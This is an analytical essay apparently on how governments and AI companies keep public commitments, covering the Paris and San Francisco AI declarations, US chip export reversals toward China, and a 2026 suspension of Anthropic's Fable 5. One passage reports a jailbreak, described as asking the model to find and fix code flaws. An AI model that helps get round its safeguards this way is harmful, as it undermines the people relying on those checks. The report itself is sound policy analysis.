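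| Commit | Developers | Disclose what models can do, their limitations and known risks | Evaluators with access to the models |
| Commit | Developers | Have ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use | People with access inside the company |
| Commit | Governments | Offer whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation | Employees, legislators, journalists |
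| Agree | All signatories | Publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Anyone |
| Recognize | Governments | The need for laws to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage | Little to check |
| Recognize | All signatories | The value of better incident reporting, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help | Little to check |
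| Recognize | Developers | The importance of internal monitoring, testing and protection for their own researchers | Little to check |
| Acknowledge | Developers | The risk that people remove the safeguards from models | Little to check |

None of these clauses has a date. The ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready before the next summit, so anyone could see when they had missed the target. If the Paris repository doesn't exist in a year, the signatories can say they are still working on it. They also named nobody to report on progress.

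Strong wording in the declarations doesn't always make a strong commitment. The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but only with standards that a national authority has established or recognised. If a country's authorities have done neither, its government has nothing to comply with. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company can cite either phrase to decline a test it dislikes.

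The shutdown clause has fewer qualifications and covers models that a company is still training or using only internally, which outsiders see least. Outsiders could go years without knowing whether a company was keeping this promise, until it needed to shut a model down. Whistleblowers are the most likely source of information about a breach, so the developers' promise depends partly on governments keeping theirs.

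On liability, the governments used one of the weaker verbs, recognising a need to clarify the law without promising to do so. If courts could make developers pay for large-scale damage, a company would face a penalty even if voters had forgotten the summit. That penalty would be close to the enforceable bet in Schelling's example of the house buyer.

The promise to publish evaluation results is the easiest to check, since anyone could see in the repository which signatories had contributed. But the signatories would decide which findings were too sensitive to publish, so one that published nothing might be either cautious or negligent. Four research and advocacy organisations endorsed the text on the Canadian list, including LawZero, represented by Yoshua Bengio. These organisations could score the signatories every six months, as Wang and colleagues scored the companies that made promises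 to the White House.

### Britain's first month as a signatory

It is early to judge the Paris Declaration, which is less than a month old, but events in Britain have already tested it. In the second half of November, just after Britain committed in Paris to provide whistleblowers with safe channels, the Commons committee listed weak protection for whistleblowers among the gaps in British safeguards. On 6 December, Reynolds rejected a legal duty to test models independently before release.

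Reynolds probably did not break the declaration. He could argue that Britain promised compliance with whatever standards its authorities set, and that companies already voluntarily let the AI Security Institute test their models. His critics could reply that the signatories promised independent evaluation "under the oversight" of national authorities, and that voluntary testing does not meet that promise.

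Public commitments are supposed to make this sort of argument possible. As reported, though, neither Reynolds's case nor Byrne's reply relied on the Paris Declaration, so it could not embarrass the government in this exchange.

### What the United States and its partners signed

The San Francisco Declaration grew out of Pax Silica, an American initiative begun in December 2025 to make allies' AI supply chains less dependent on China. Pax Silica had 24 members in June 2026, according to Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs it (Tao 2026, *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*). Far fewer signed the new declaration on 15 November.

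Press reports disagreed about how many governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the first day. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), relying on the *Financial Times*, counted nine that evening. The State Department's release named ten, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026): Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Ten is therefore the right number for that day. American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within the week.

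The signatories agreed that economic security is fundamental to national security and described two kinds of asset to protect. "Sensitive technologies" include goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities whose theft or transfer could give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage. "Critical infrastructure" includes ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. The declaration also proposes five working groups, on subjects including pro-innovation policy and security.

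The signatories called for stronger enforcement of their own national rules but adopted no shared list of controlled technologies and no legally binding restrictions on exports to China, according to the Chinese news report *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (凤凰网, 2026). Outsiders will be able to see whether the working groups meet, but they will find it harder to judge whether a government has broken its commitment to protect a technology, because the signatories did not specify exactly which technologies the commitment covers.

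### Objections and replies

Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that, before the signing, European governments raised concerns about vague definitions and the risk to the European Union's freedom to make its own rules. Some member states feared that Washington could use broad terms to press them into new restrictions. They had reason to worry, because a Biden administration plan for controlling AI chips had put some of them in a less favoured category than others, though Trump's administration dropped the plan before it took effect.

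The two sides also disagreed about what to call the technology. The United States wanted "Super Intelligence". The Commission, whose AI Act sets legal duties for "artificial intelligence", wanted a note saying that it understood the phrase to mean AI, and the final text has such a footnote for some participants. The signatories therefore don't all mean the same thing by the declaration's main term. The footnote made it easier for Europeans to sign, but it would also make it easier for a signatory to argue later that a clause didn't cover what it had done.

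China objected to being excluded. Its foreign ministry said that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, predicted that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation, and make the signatories' own companies lose markets. China has an obvious interest in this argument, but European officials whose countries trade heavily with China have similar worries about the economic costs.

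Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) examined the harder question in Washington, which was the funding behind Pax Silica. In March the State Department had announced that it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductors. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also proposed up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, but the public listing gave the programme's estimated total funding as $0, which may be a clerical matter. Spending would distinguish a serious American commitment from an empty one, but foreign governments can't yet see it.

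Signatories defended the declaration as a joint effort that no country could manage alone. Helberg told the *Financial Times* that chip designs, chipmaking machines and shipping ports may all be in different countries, and that the participants had now accepted shared responsibility for their security. Erez Askal, the head of Israel's National AI Directorate, answered the charge that members give up independence by saying, "True technological sovereignty is not built in isolation" (Israel National News, *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, 2026).

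The State Department had described Pax Silica as "not about isolating others". Asia Times thought the initiative's original declaration was clearly aimed at China, though it did not name the country. Both positions can be sincere, since a government may want to reduce its dependence on a supplier without wanting to harm it. But a supplier that loses its customers and access to their technology has little reason to care whether the harm was intended.

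### Reaching governments that did not sign

A declaration does not commit a government that stayed away, but it can still affect that government through others. The Paris Declaration could do this through companies, because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Some of the most important American developers have therefore promised to disclose risks and maintain shutdown mechanisms, although their government promised nothing. If Washington wanted one of them to skip a disclosure, the company could cite its promise as a reason to refuse. The company would probably still obey a legal order, and the promise puts it at a disadvantage against competitors that never signed.

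The San Francisco Declaration could put pressure on China because its signatories make or ship goods that Chinese companies want. That pressure would depend on the signatories agreeing which goods to withhold and then withholding them even when their own companies lose sales, not on China's reputation or anyone's sense of shame.

### Britain and Japan, which signed both

Britain and Japan are on both lists. If the Netherlands signed after San Francisco, as American officials expected, it would be the third. Finland helped launch the Call for Control and is also a Pax Silica member, but it was not among the ten.

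A government can keep both promises. Some of their aims overlap, because a thief who steals a powerful model can remove its safeguards, a risk the Paris developers acknowledged. A country that improves security at its laboratories therefore serves both declarations.

The declarations conflict mainly over information. In Paris, Britain and Japan agreed to help build a public repository, which could include protocols for attacking a model to find its flaws, and to make evaluation methods accessible to countries in different regions. In San Francisco, they agreed to protect sensitive technologies, including knowledge. A hostile government could learn from some test results which models help most with cyberattacks. Officials could satisfy both texts by calling such results sensitive and keeping them out of the repository, but the more broadly they defined "sensitive", the less they would share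 under the Paris promise.

The two groups also differ on regulation. *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, reports that Helberg announced a declaration favouring pro-growth policies over restrictions at a Pax Silica summit in June. One of the five new working groups deals with "pro-innovation" policy. The Paris signatories also want innovation, so this doesn't contradict their text. But a British minister accused of neglecting the safety standards promised in Paris could now answer that Britain also promised its allies to encourage innovation.

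China could also use the two declarations against each other. The Paris Declaration is open to new signatories, and its current signatories may one day want China to join their common framework for testing models. They wrote that the opportunities and risks of frontier models are "inherently global". Beijing could ask Britain and Japan why, in that case, they joined an arrangement designed to work without China. If they cited national security, Beijing would have a ready excuse for staying out of the framework.

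## The American reversals on AI chip exports to China

The governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration promised to protect sensitive technologies without saying exactly which ones. Since 2022 the United States has been much more specific about its own AI chips, and officials from two administrations have explained in public why China must not have the best of them. They have also reversed themselves repeatedly, sometimes toward tighter controls and sometimes toward looser ones, while Congress watched closely. Most of the summit declarations were too vague to break, so chip exports are a better test of public commitments.

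Export rules bind companies but hardly bind the government that writes them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the controls, and a 2018 law lets it change them without prior notice or public comment. If anything holds an administration to its position, it must be officials' past statements about the rules and the people who remember those statements.

### From the first controls to a rule nobody enforced

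Companies train and run AI models on chips that perform many calculations at once, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. In late August 2022 Joe Biden's administration notified Nvidia and its competitor AMD of limits on their chip exports. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a general rule covering advanced chips and the manufacture of semiconductors in China, described in Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the stated aim was to keep cutting-edge processors from the Chinese military and surveillance agencies. A year later the Bureau widened the rule because companies could still sell slightly weaker versions of the same chips.

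In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around the limits and it let China do AI, she would control it "the very next day". Nine days later she made a statement that was hard to reconcile with this warning, saying that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China as long as it held back the most powerful ones. Nvidia then sold China the H20, a chip it had designed to fit under the limits, and the United States did not control its export until April 2025.

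Biden's administration issued its most ambitious rule on 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office. The AI diffusion rule sorted the world into tiers for access to American chips and also covered some model weights. Its goal, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025), was to keep advanced models from malicious actors while giving trustworthy foreign buyers access to American technology. Industry and allied governments protested. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, Donald Trump's administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025).

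The replacement never came. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, told a House committee that he didn't think the old rule was "worth replacing" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). He said it would have stymied AI around the world.

Leaving the rule unrepealed but unenforced created confusion. In May 2026 the Bureau had to remind exporters that they needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. That requirement dated from November 2023 and had never lapsed, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, asked why the guidance seemed to let Chinese firms keep advanced chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. When Kessler replied that such companies should report themselves,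 Huizenga called this "a frickin' circle that you talk in".

### The H20 and the H200

The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. Nvidia told investors that officials had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the administration let sales resume, after intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a trade deal on magnets made from rare earths, a group of metals whose processing China dominates. He also told CNBC that Washington wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, the H20. In August the administration announced that it would take 15 percent of the revenue from H20 sales to China. The fee did not address the concern officials had raised in April, that the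 chip could be used in a supercomputer.

Trump met Chinese president Xi Jinping in South Korea in October and said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, though not Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line at the time. In December he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the proceeds going to the United States (ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026)). The H200 has roughly six times the processing power of the H20 and is one generation behind Blackwell.

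Until then officials had applied a "presumption of denial" to such chips, meaning that they would normally refuse a licence. From 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for buyers in China, on several conditions:

- Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
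- The exports may not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips for American buyers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment before it leaves.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, so that banned organisations can't use the chips remotely.

The Bureau justified the change as necessary for "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. Washington had also cited national security when it banned such chips. A government can defend either policy on those grounds, because selling chips earns money for American companies and withholding them slows a rival. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the United States raised its own import tariffs on the same class of chips at the same time. Nvidia's chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan, so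 a chip that must pass through an American laboratory on its way to China is probably subject to the tariff.

Few chips reached China under this arrangement. Nvidia and AMD applied to sell more than 3.4 million H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties. By 11 May 2026 the Bureau had approved 879,868, about a quarter, according to a House committee's figures in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). On 14 July Kessler told Congress that the quantity delivered was "trivial" (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China, despite its licences.

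By then Washington was tightening again. On 12 November Huang had announced that he was leaving Nvidia over an affair with a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Chinese firms use for remote access to advanced chips. US intelligence agencies suspected her of spying for China. On 15 November, the same month Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Bureau released a rule on remote access. Nvidia reinstated Huang within weeks of his announcement.

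The BIS interim final rule on remote access to GPUs requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere if it will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s. Data centres already providing this computing power have 90 days to get a licence. The same document finally repealed most of the diffusion rule.

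The official reason was to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Agencies don't usually publicize that other departments wrote their rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had complained days earlier that Lutnick's department was slow to restrict exports to Megaspeed.

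### What officials ruled out and what they allowed

American officials rarely said they would "never" sell a chip. They usually described a danger or set a limit, which made a later change easier to defend.

| What officials had said | What happened later |
|---|---|
| October 2022: controls would keep cutting-edge processors from China's military | By May 2026 the Bureau had approved H200-class sales to companies that the Pentagon says have military ties |
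| December 2023: a chip redesigned around the limits would face controls the next day | The H20 faced none until April 2025 |
| April 2025: the H20 could end up in a supercomputer | Sales resumed three months later, with a 15 percent fee |
| July 2025: China was getting only the fourth-best chip | Trump allowed the H200 five months later |
| November 2025: Blackwell was not for "other people" | The ban on direct sales still stands, though Chinese firms could rent advanced chips abroad |

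The approvals are the most striking departure from the 2022 controls. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military. An approval isn't a completed sale, and a company with military ties may use its chips for civilian work such as online retail. But the 2022 controls were supposed to keep the best chips out of China so that the United States wouldn't have to distinguish civilian from military use.

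The commitment to keep Blackwell chips from China has lasted about a year. It was the simplest of these commitments, since it named one product line and Trump made it himself. That may have made it harder to drop, but we can't tell from the evidence, because he may simply have wanted to keep Nvidia's best chips from China.

### What Congress objected to

In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. The White House and Nvidia lobbied against it, and lawmakers dropped it from the final defence bill, according to Lawfare. Two months after the Senate vote, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China.

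Six senators, three from each party, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 30 April 2026. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, it would require 30 days' notice to Congress before the Commerce Department licenses advanced AI chips for China. It would also write the ban on the most capable chips into law. By July, lawmakers planned to attach it, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three with support from both parties (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026).

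Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed for the chip measures proposed for the defence bill. He first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). The current version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips shipped abroad (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has not yet passed the defence bill.

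Lawmakers backed these bills for different reasons, not simply to punish reneging. Some dislike the sales themselves, some object to the repeated policy changes, and some are reacting to the scandal at Nvidia.

Members of Congress disliked the sales before Trump reversed himself on the H200. The Senate had already passed the GAIN AI Act, so the act's supporters can't have been punishing that reversal. Many lawmakers had firm views by then, so Chaudoin's finding that people with firm views on trade mostly ignore broken commitments applies to them. Critics in Congress complained mainly about loosening the rules and about delays in tightening them, although tightening is as much a reversal as loosening.

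The scandal explains the timing of the latest steps. Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that lawmakers and advocates said the scandal made the bills more likely to pass. Scott endorsed the bills almost a year after Trump announced the H200 sales but only three weeks after Huang resigned. Senator John Kennedy asked for Bessent and Lutnick to testify together and wanted to know what had happened at Nvidia and whether it affected national security (China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026)).

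Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the clearest complaint about inconsistency. He said in July that Trump had turned export controls "into a bargaining chip" and weakened existing safeguards by approving licences. But Meeks disliked the policy too, so his complaint mixes the two objections. Senate Democrats also pressed Trump over chips while he met Xi in September (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)).

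Republicans mostly directed their anger at officials below the president. Huizenga attacked Kessler. When Lutnick withdrew from a Senate hearing, Scott called it "troubling and potentially telling" and threatened to compel him to appear (ChinaTechNews' *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026)). Lutnick backed down and is due to testify on 17 December.

Senator Jim Banks, the Republican who leads the AI OVERWATCH Act, went further in sparing Trump by presenting the bill as "codifying" the controls in Trump's own H200 rule (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Like the Eastern European governments that quoted the Community's declarations, Banks used the president's words to support something the president might not want. Neither Banks nor a Republican who voted for the bill would have to accuse Trump of breaking his word.

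An ordinary opinion poll on chip sales would not show how much voters mind the inconsistency, because people who oppose the sales and people who resent the broken commitment would give the same answer. Telling the two groups apart would require an experiment like Tomz's. Without one, the bills show only that selling chips to China is unpopular in Congress.

The reversals have still hurt the administration politically. Lutnick faces a hostile hearing, and Congress may pass laws limiting the administration's freedom to license exports. But those laws would also restrict future presidents, so they don't fit well with the idea of an audience cost, which is a penalty for the leader who backs down.

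### Allies asked to follow a moving line

The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Leading suppliers of these machines include ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Negotiators softened the maintenance provision, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of being banned from doing so. ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China.

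A Dutch minister deciding whether to comply would have to consider whether the United States will hold its own companies to a similar standard. In 2025 it relaxed its limits on the H20 within three months and on the H200 within the year, in exchange for trade concessions and a share of the proceeds. If it did so again after the Netherlands had restricted ASML, Dutch companies would have lost Chinese customers while Nvidia regained its own. A statute would reassure the minister more than another statement, because a president can't repeal it alone, though the 18-month limit in the AI OVERWATCH Act is less reassuring.

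The United States has also changed its rules for allies that had no part in the decision. In July 2026 the Trump administration loosened controls on the United Arab Emirates, which made it easier for Nvidia to sell chips there. But on 15 November, the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, the Bureau released the remote-access rule, which requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. The rule exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters, so the burden falls on companies from other countries.

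The United States had grounds for the decision, since Megaspeed is based in Singapore and American investigators suspect it of diverting chips to China. But Singapore had just accepted "shared responsibility" for security, and might reasonably have expected the United States to treat it as more than a route for diverted chips.

### What the flexibility bought

Some of the reversals did win concessions from China. After the October 2025 meeting, the United States suspended its affiliates rule, which extended restrictions on listed Chinese companies to firms they owned. In exchange, China suspended the export controls on rare earths it had announced on 9 October. It also agreed to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which in effect removed controls dating from 2023 (Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*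 (2025)).

The affiliates rule took effect on 29 September, ten days before China announced its new controls, and the suspension began on 10 November. The bargain looks smaller because each side gave up something it had introduced only weeks earlier, which left both roughly where they had been in the summer. The licences undoing the 2023 controls, however, were a real gain for American manufacturers. The American suspension was to last a year unless Washington extended it, so the issue could come back.

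The United States also seems to have held back without announcing it. Meeks complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to its main blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. In June 2026 Reuters reported that officials had put off listing more than 100 companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

Defenders of the chip sales also argue that Chinese developers who build their software for Nvidia's chips will keep buying them, leaving China's own chipmakers with fewer customers. Lutnick made this argument crudely in July 2025. Under the January rule, the United States would also keep the larger share of each product and know who was buying. The long-term trend supports the defenders too. As Morrison Foerster notes, the controls have expanded since October 2022, though "in fits and starts", and Chinese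 companies have less legal access to the best chips now than four years ago.

The argument about dependence has held up poorly, because it requires China to buy the chips. Hardly any H200s arrived, and Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. It still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced products, so some dependence remains at the lower end.

The conditions also had weaknesses. According to Meeks, Nvidia's general counsel told lawmakers in early December that he knew of no checks on H200s after they reached China (EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia's Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026)). If nobody checked, Washington couldn't know whether buyers were keeping the promises their licences depended on.

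Critics of the sales say American flexibility has shown China that US security rules can be bargained away. Lawfare describes some who would ban all AI chip sales to China rather than try to separate civilian from military buyers. The record since 2025 gives the critics a good case. Officials first described the H20 as a security risk, then allowed its sale in exchange for magnets, then charged a fee on the sales. Chinese negotiators now have good reason to ask what it would take to lift the next restriction that officials justify on national security grounds.

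American companies may also doubt Washington to keep its commitments. Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 even though it held licences, and it said the process had taken more than half a year. If Nvidia had trusted the permission to last, it would probably have shipped what it could. But it was also managing a scandal, and the Chinese government was discouraging its customers there from buying, so its decision is only weak evidence of distrust.

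### China's pledge of self-reliance

China's leaders have also publicly committed to technological self-reliance. In 2015 the industrial plan "Made in China 2025" set a goal of producing 70 percent of core components and basic materials at home within ten years. The five-year plan adopted in 2021 called self-reliance in science and technology a strategic support for national development. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China should rely on itself in AI, including high-end chips.

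Beijing has warned companies not to buy American chips, and Lutnick's remark about addiction seems to have contributed. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials found it insulting and had begun discouraging purchases of the H20. Lutnick was trying to convince Americans that the sales were safe, but his remark also reached the people in China he hoped would become dependent on the chips. After that, letting its companies buy them would have embarrassed a government committed to self-reliance.

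It is hard to tell whether the pledge binds Beijing, because China would want customers for its own chipmakers even if Xi had never mentioned self-reliance. American pledges to lead in AI are hard to test for the same reason. The pledge may still affect how openly Chinese companies can buy American chips. Nvidia and AMD would hardly have applied to sell 3.4 million chips unless Chinese companies wanted a great many, so Beijing's warnings probably hurt its own AI industry.

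Renting chips abroad reduced that sacrifice. A Chinese developer using a data centre in Singapore could train its models on Nvidia's hardware while Chinese officials reported progress towards independence in statistics and speeches. The November rule threatens this arrangement. If Washington enforces it, Chinese companies will have to rely more on domestic chips, as Beijing originally asked them to.

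Chinese officials nevertheless object to the restrictions. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the three bills before Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A government can want independence from American chips in ten years and access to them now, but saying both in public weakens each claim. Washington learns from the complaints that the controls hurt, and from the pledge that China will leave the market as soon as it can, which gives Washington less reason to sell.

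### Whether the hard line helped

When American officials bargained over chips in 2025, they had nothing like the bet that made the house buyer's price limit believable in Schelling's example. Congress hadn't passed a law against the sales, the Senate's attempt to pass one failed at the White House's request, and Trump's supporters in Congress blamed his subordinates rather than him. Beijing could see all this, and it saw Washington drop its position on the H20 in three months.

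The controls gave the United States something to trade because China wanted the chips. That would have been true even if no official had called the H20 dangerous. The statements about danger added little leverage and made the trade harder to justify, because each sale looked like a risk the government had accepted for money. They also made the next warning less believable. On balance, the public hard line probably made later bargaining somewhat harder for the United States, though the damage came from combining it with quick reversals. If officials had said from the start that some controls were for trading and others were not, they could have sold the H20 without casting doubt on the Blackwell ban.

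If the defence bill passes, American negotiators will be able to say truthfully that they can't offer Blackwell chips for at least 18 months. Schelling recommended this kind of constraint, and Chinese negotiators would have to take it seriously. But it would also leave the United States with less to trade. If China restricted rare earths again, as it did in October 2025, American carmakers and weapons manufacturers would feel the shortage quickly, and the president would have to end it without offering Nvidia's best chips.

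## American promises to win the AI race

Donald Trump has promised that American companies will stay ahead in AI and that his government won't hold them back. When a president has told voters that the country is in a race, any limit on American models can seem to help China, and he may struggle to impose one even if he thinks it is necessary. The best test of this idea so far came in the summer of 2026, when his administration restricted three American models.

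### What Trump promised the industry

Trump campaigned on repealing Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which he called dangerous, and rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's dominance in AI. In July he opened the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025), a plan for winning the race, by calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan directed officials to find and remove burdensome regulations. In December he cited American leadership as the reason to act against state AI laws (White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

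Trump promised to lead in AI, which is a vague goal, and to do it by leaving companies alone. The promise to leave companies alone is easier to test, because a company would notice at once if officials stopped it from releasing a model.

### The order Trump called off

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected users. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about it. Officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order under which companies could volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the idea, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

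Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony hours beforehand. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said, explaining that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*). He added that the order "could have been a blocker" (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*). Two days earlier, JD Vance had said that Trump wanted to "win the AI race against all other countries", though Vance also spoke of protecting people.

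Kahn attributed the change of mind to last-minute lobbying. David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, phoned the president that day. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that build advanced models, made similar calls. Sacks, who regards competition with China as a potentially existential race, reportedly told Trump that voluntary testing would turn into licensing in practice, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory.

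Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports that some sources gave a more mundane reason for the delay: several invited chief executives couldn't attend. Kahn wrote that executives were already on their way to Washington. Whatever the immediate cause, Trump evidently thought protecting the American lead in AI was a respectable reason to give in public.

Twelve days later he signed an order that let companies give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. One commentator who compared the order with a leaked text of the May draft found almost no other important differences. The argument about the race therefore seems to have delayed the order by less than two weeks and shortened the testing period by up to 60 days.

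Trump's own promise may have had little to do with even that. He spoke of losing the lead, never of breaking his word, and a president who had made no promise but wanted to stay ahead could have raised the same objection. The promise may have influenced him indirectly, by winning him supporters in Silicon Valley who admired him for removing rules and could call him when he was about to add one.

### Nineteen days without Fable

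In the order he signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump reassured companies that nothing in the section on frontier models authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House advertised this as one of the order's main features in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

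Ten days later, Anthropic received a government letter barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable has the same underlying abilities as Mythos, with extra safeguards for general use. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It warned that applying the same standard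 to everyone would essentially stop all releases of frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and public procedures.

Officials had apparently first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls, and Fable returned the next day with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic warned that the filters would also block some ordinary coding and debugging. It agreed to give the government access to future models before release.

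OpenAI had meanwhile shown the government its next model, GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who was taking part. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, and that it had agreed because this seemed the best route to a wider release. The administration approved that release on 8 July.

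The government's feud with Anthropic may explain why Anthropic got an order and OpenAI got a request, but it can't explain why the government wanted to restrain both. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had then labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Some observers thought the action against the company had little to do with AI policy. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government was probably using the law to hurt a company it disliked. Kahn had noted in May that officials paid less attention to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although it was almost as capable as Mythos. But two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to hold back a model as well.

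### Whether the scheme is really voluntary

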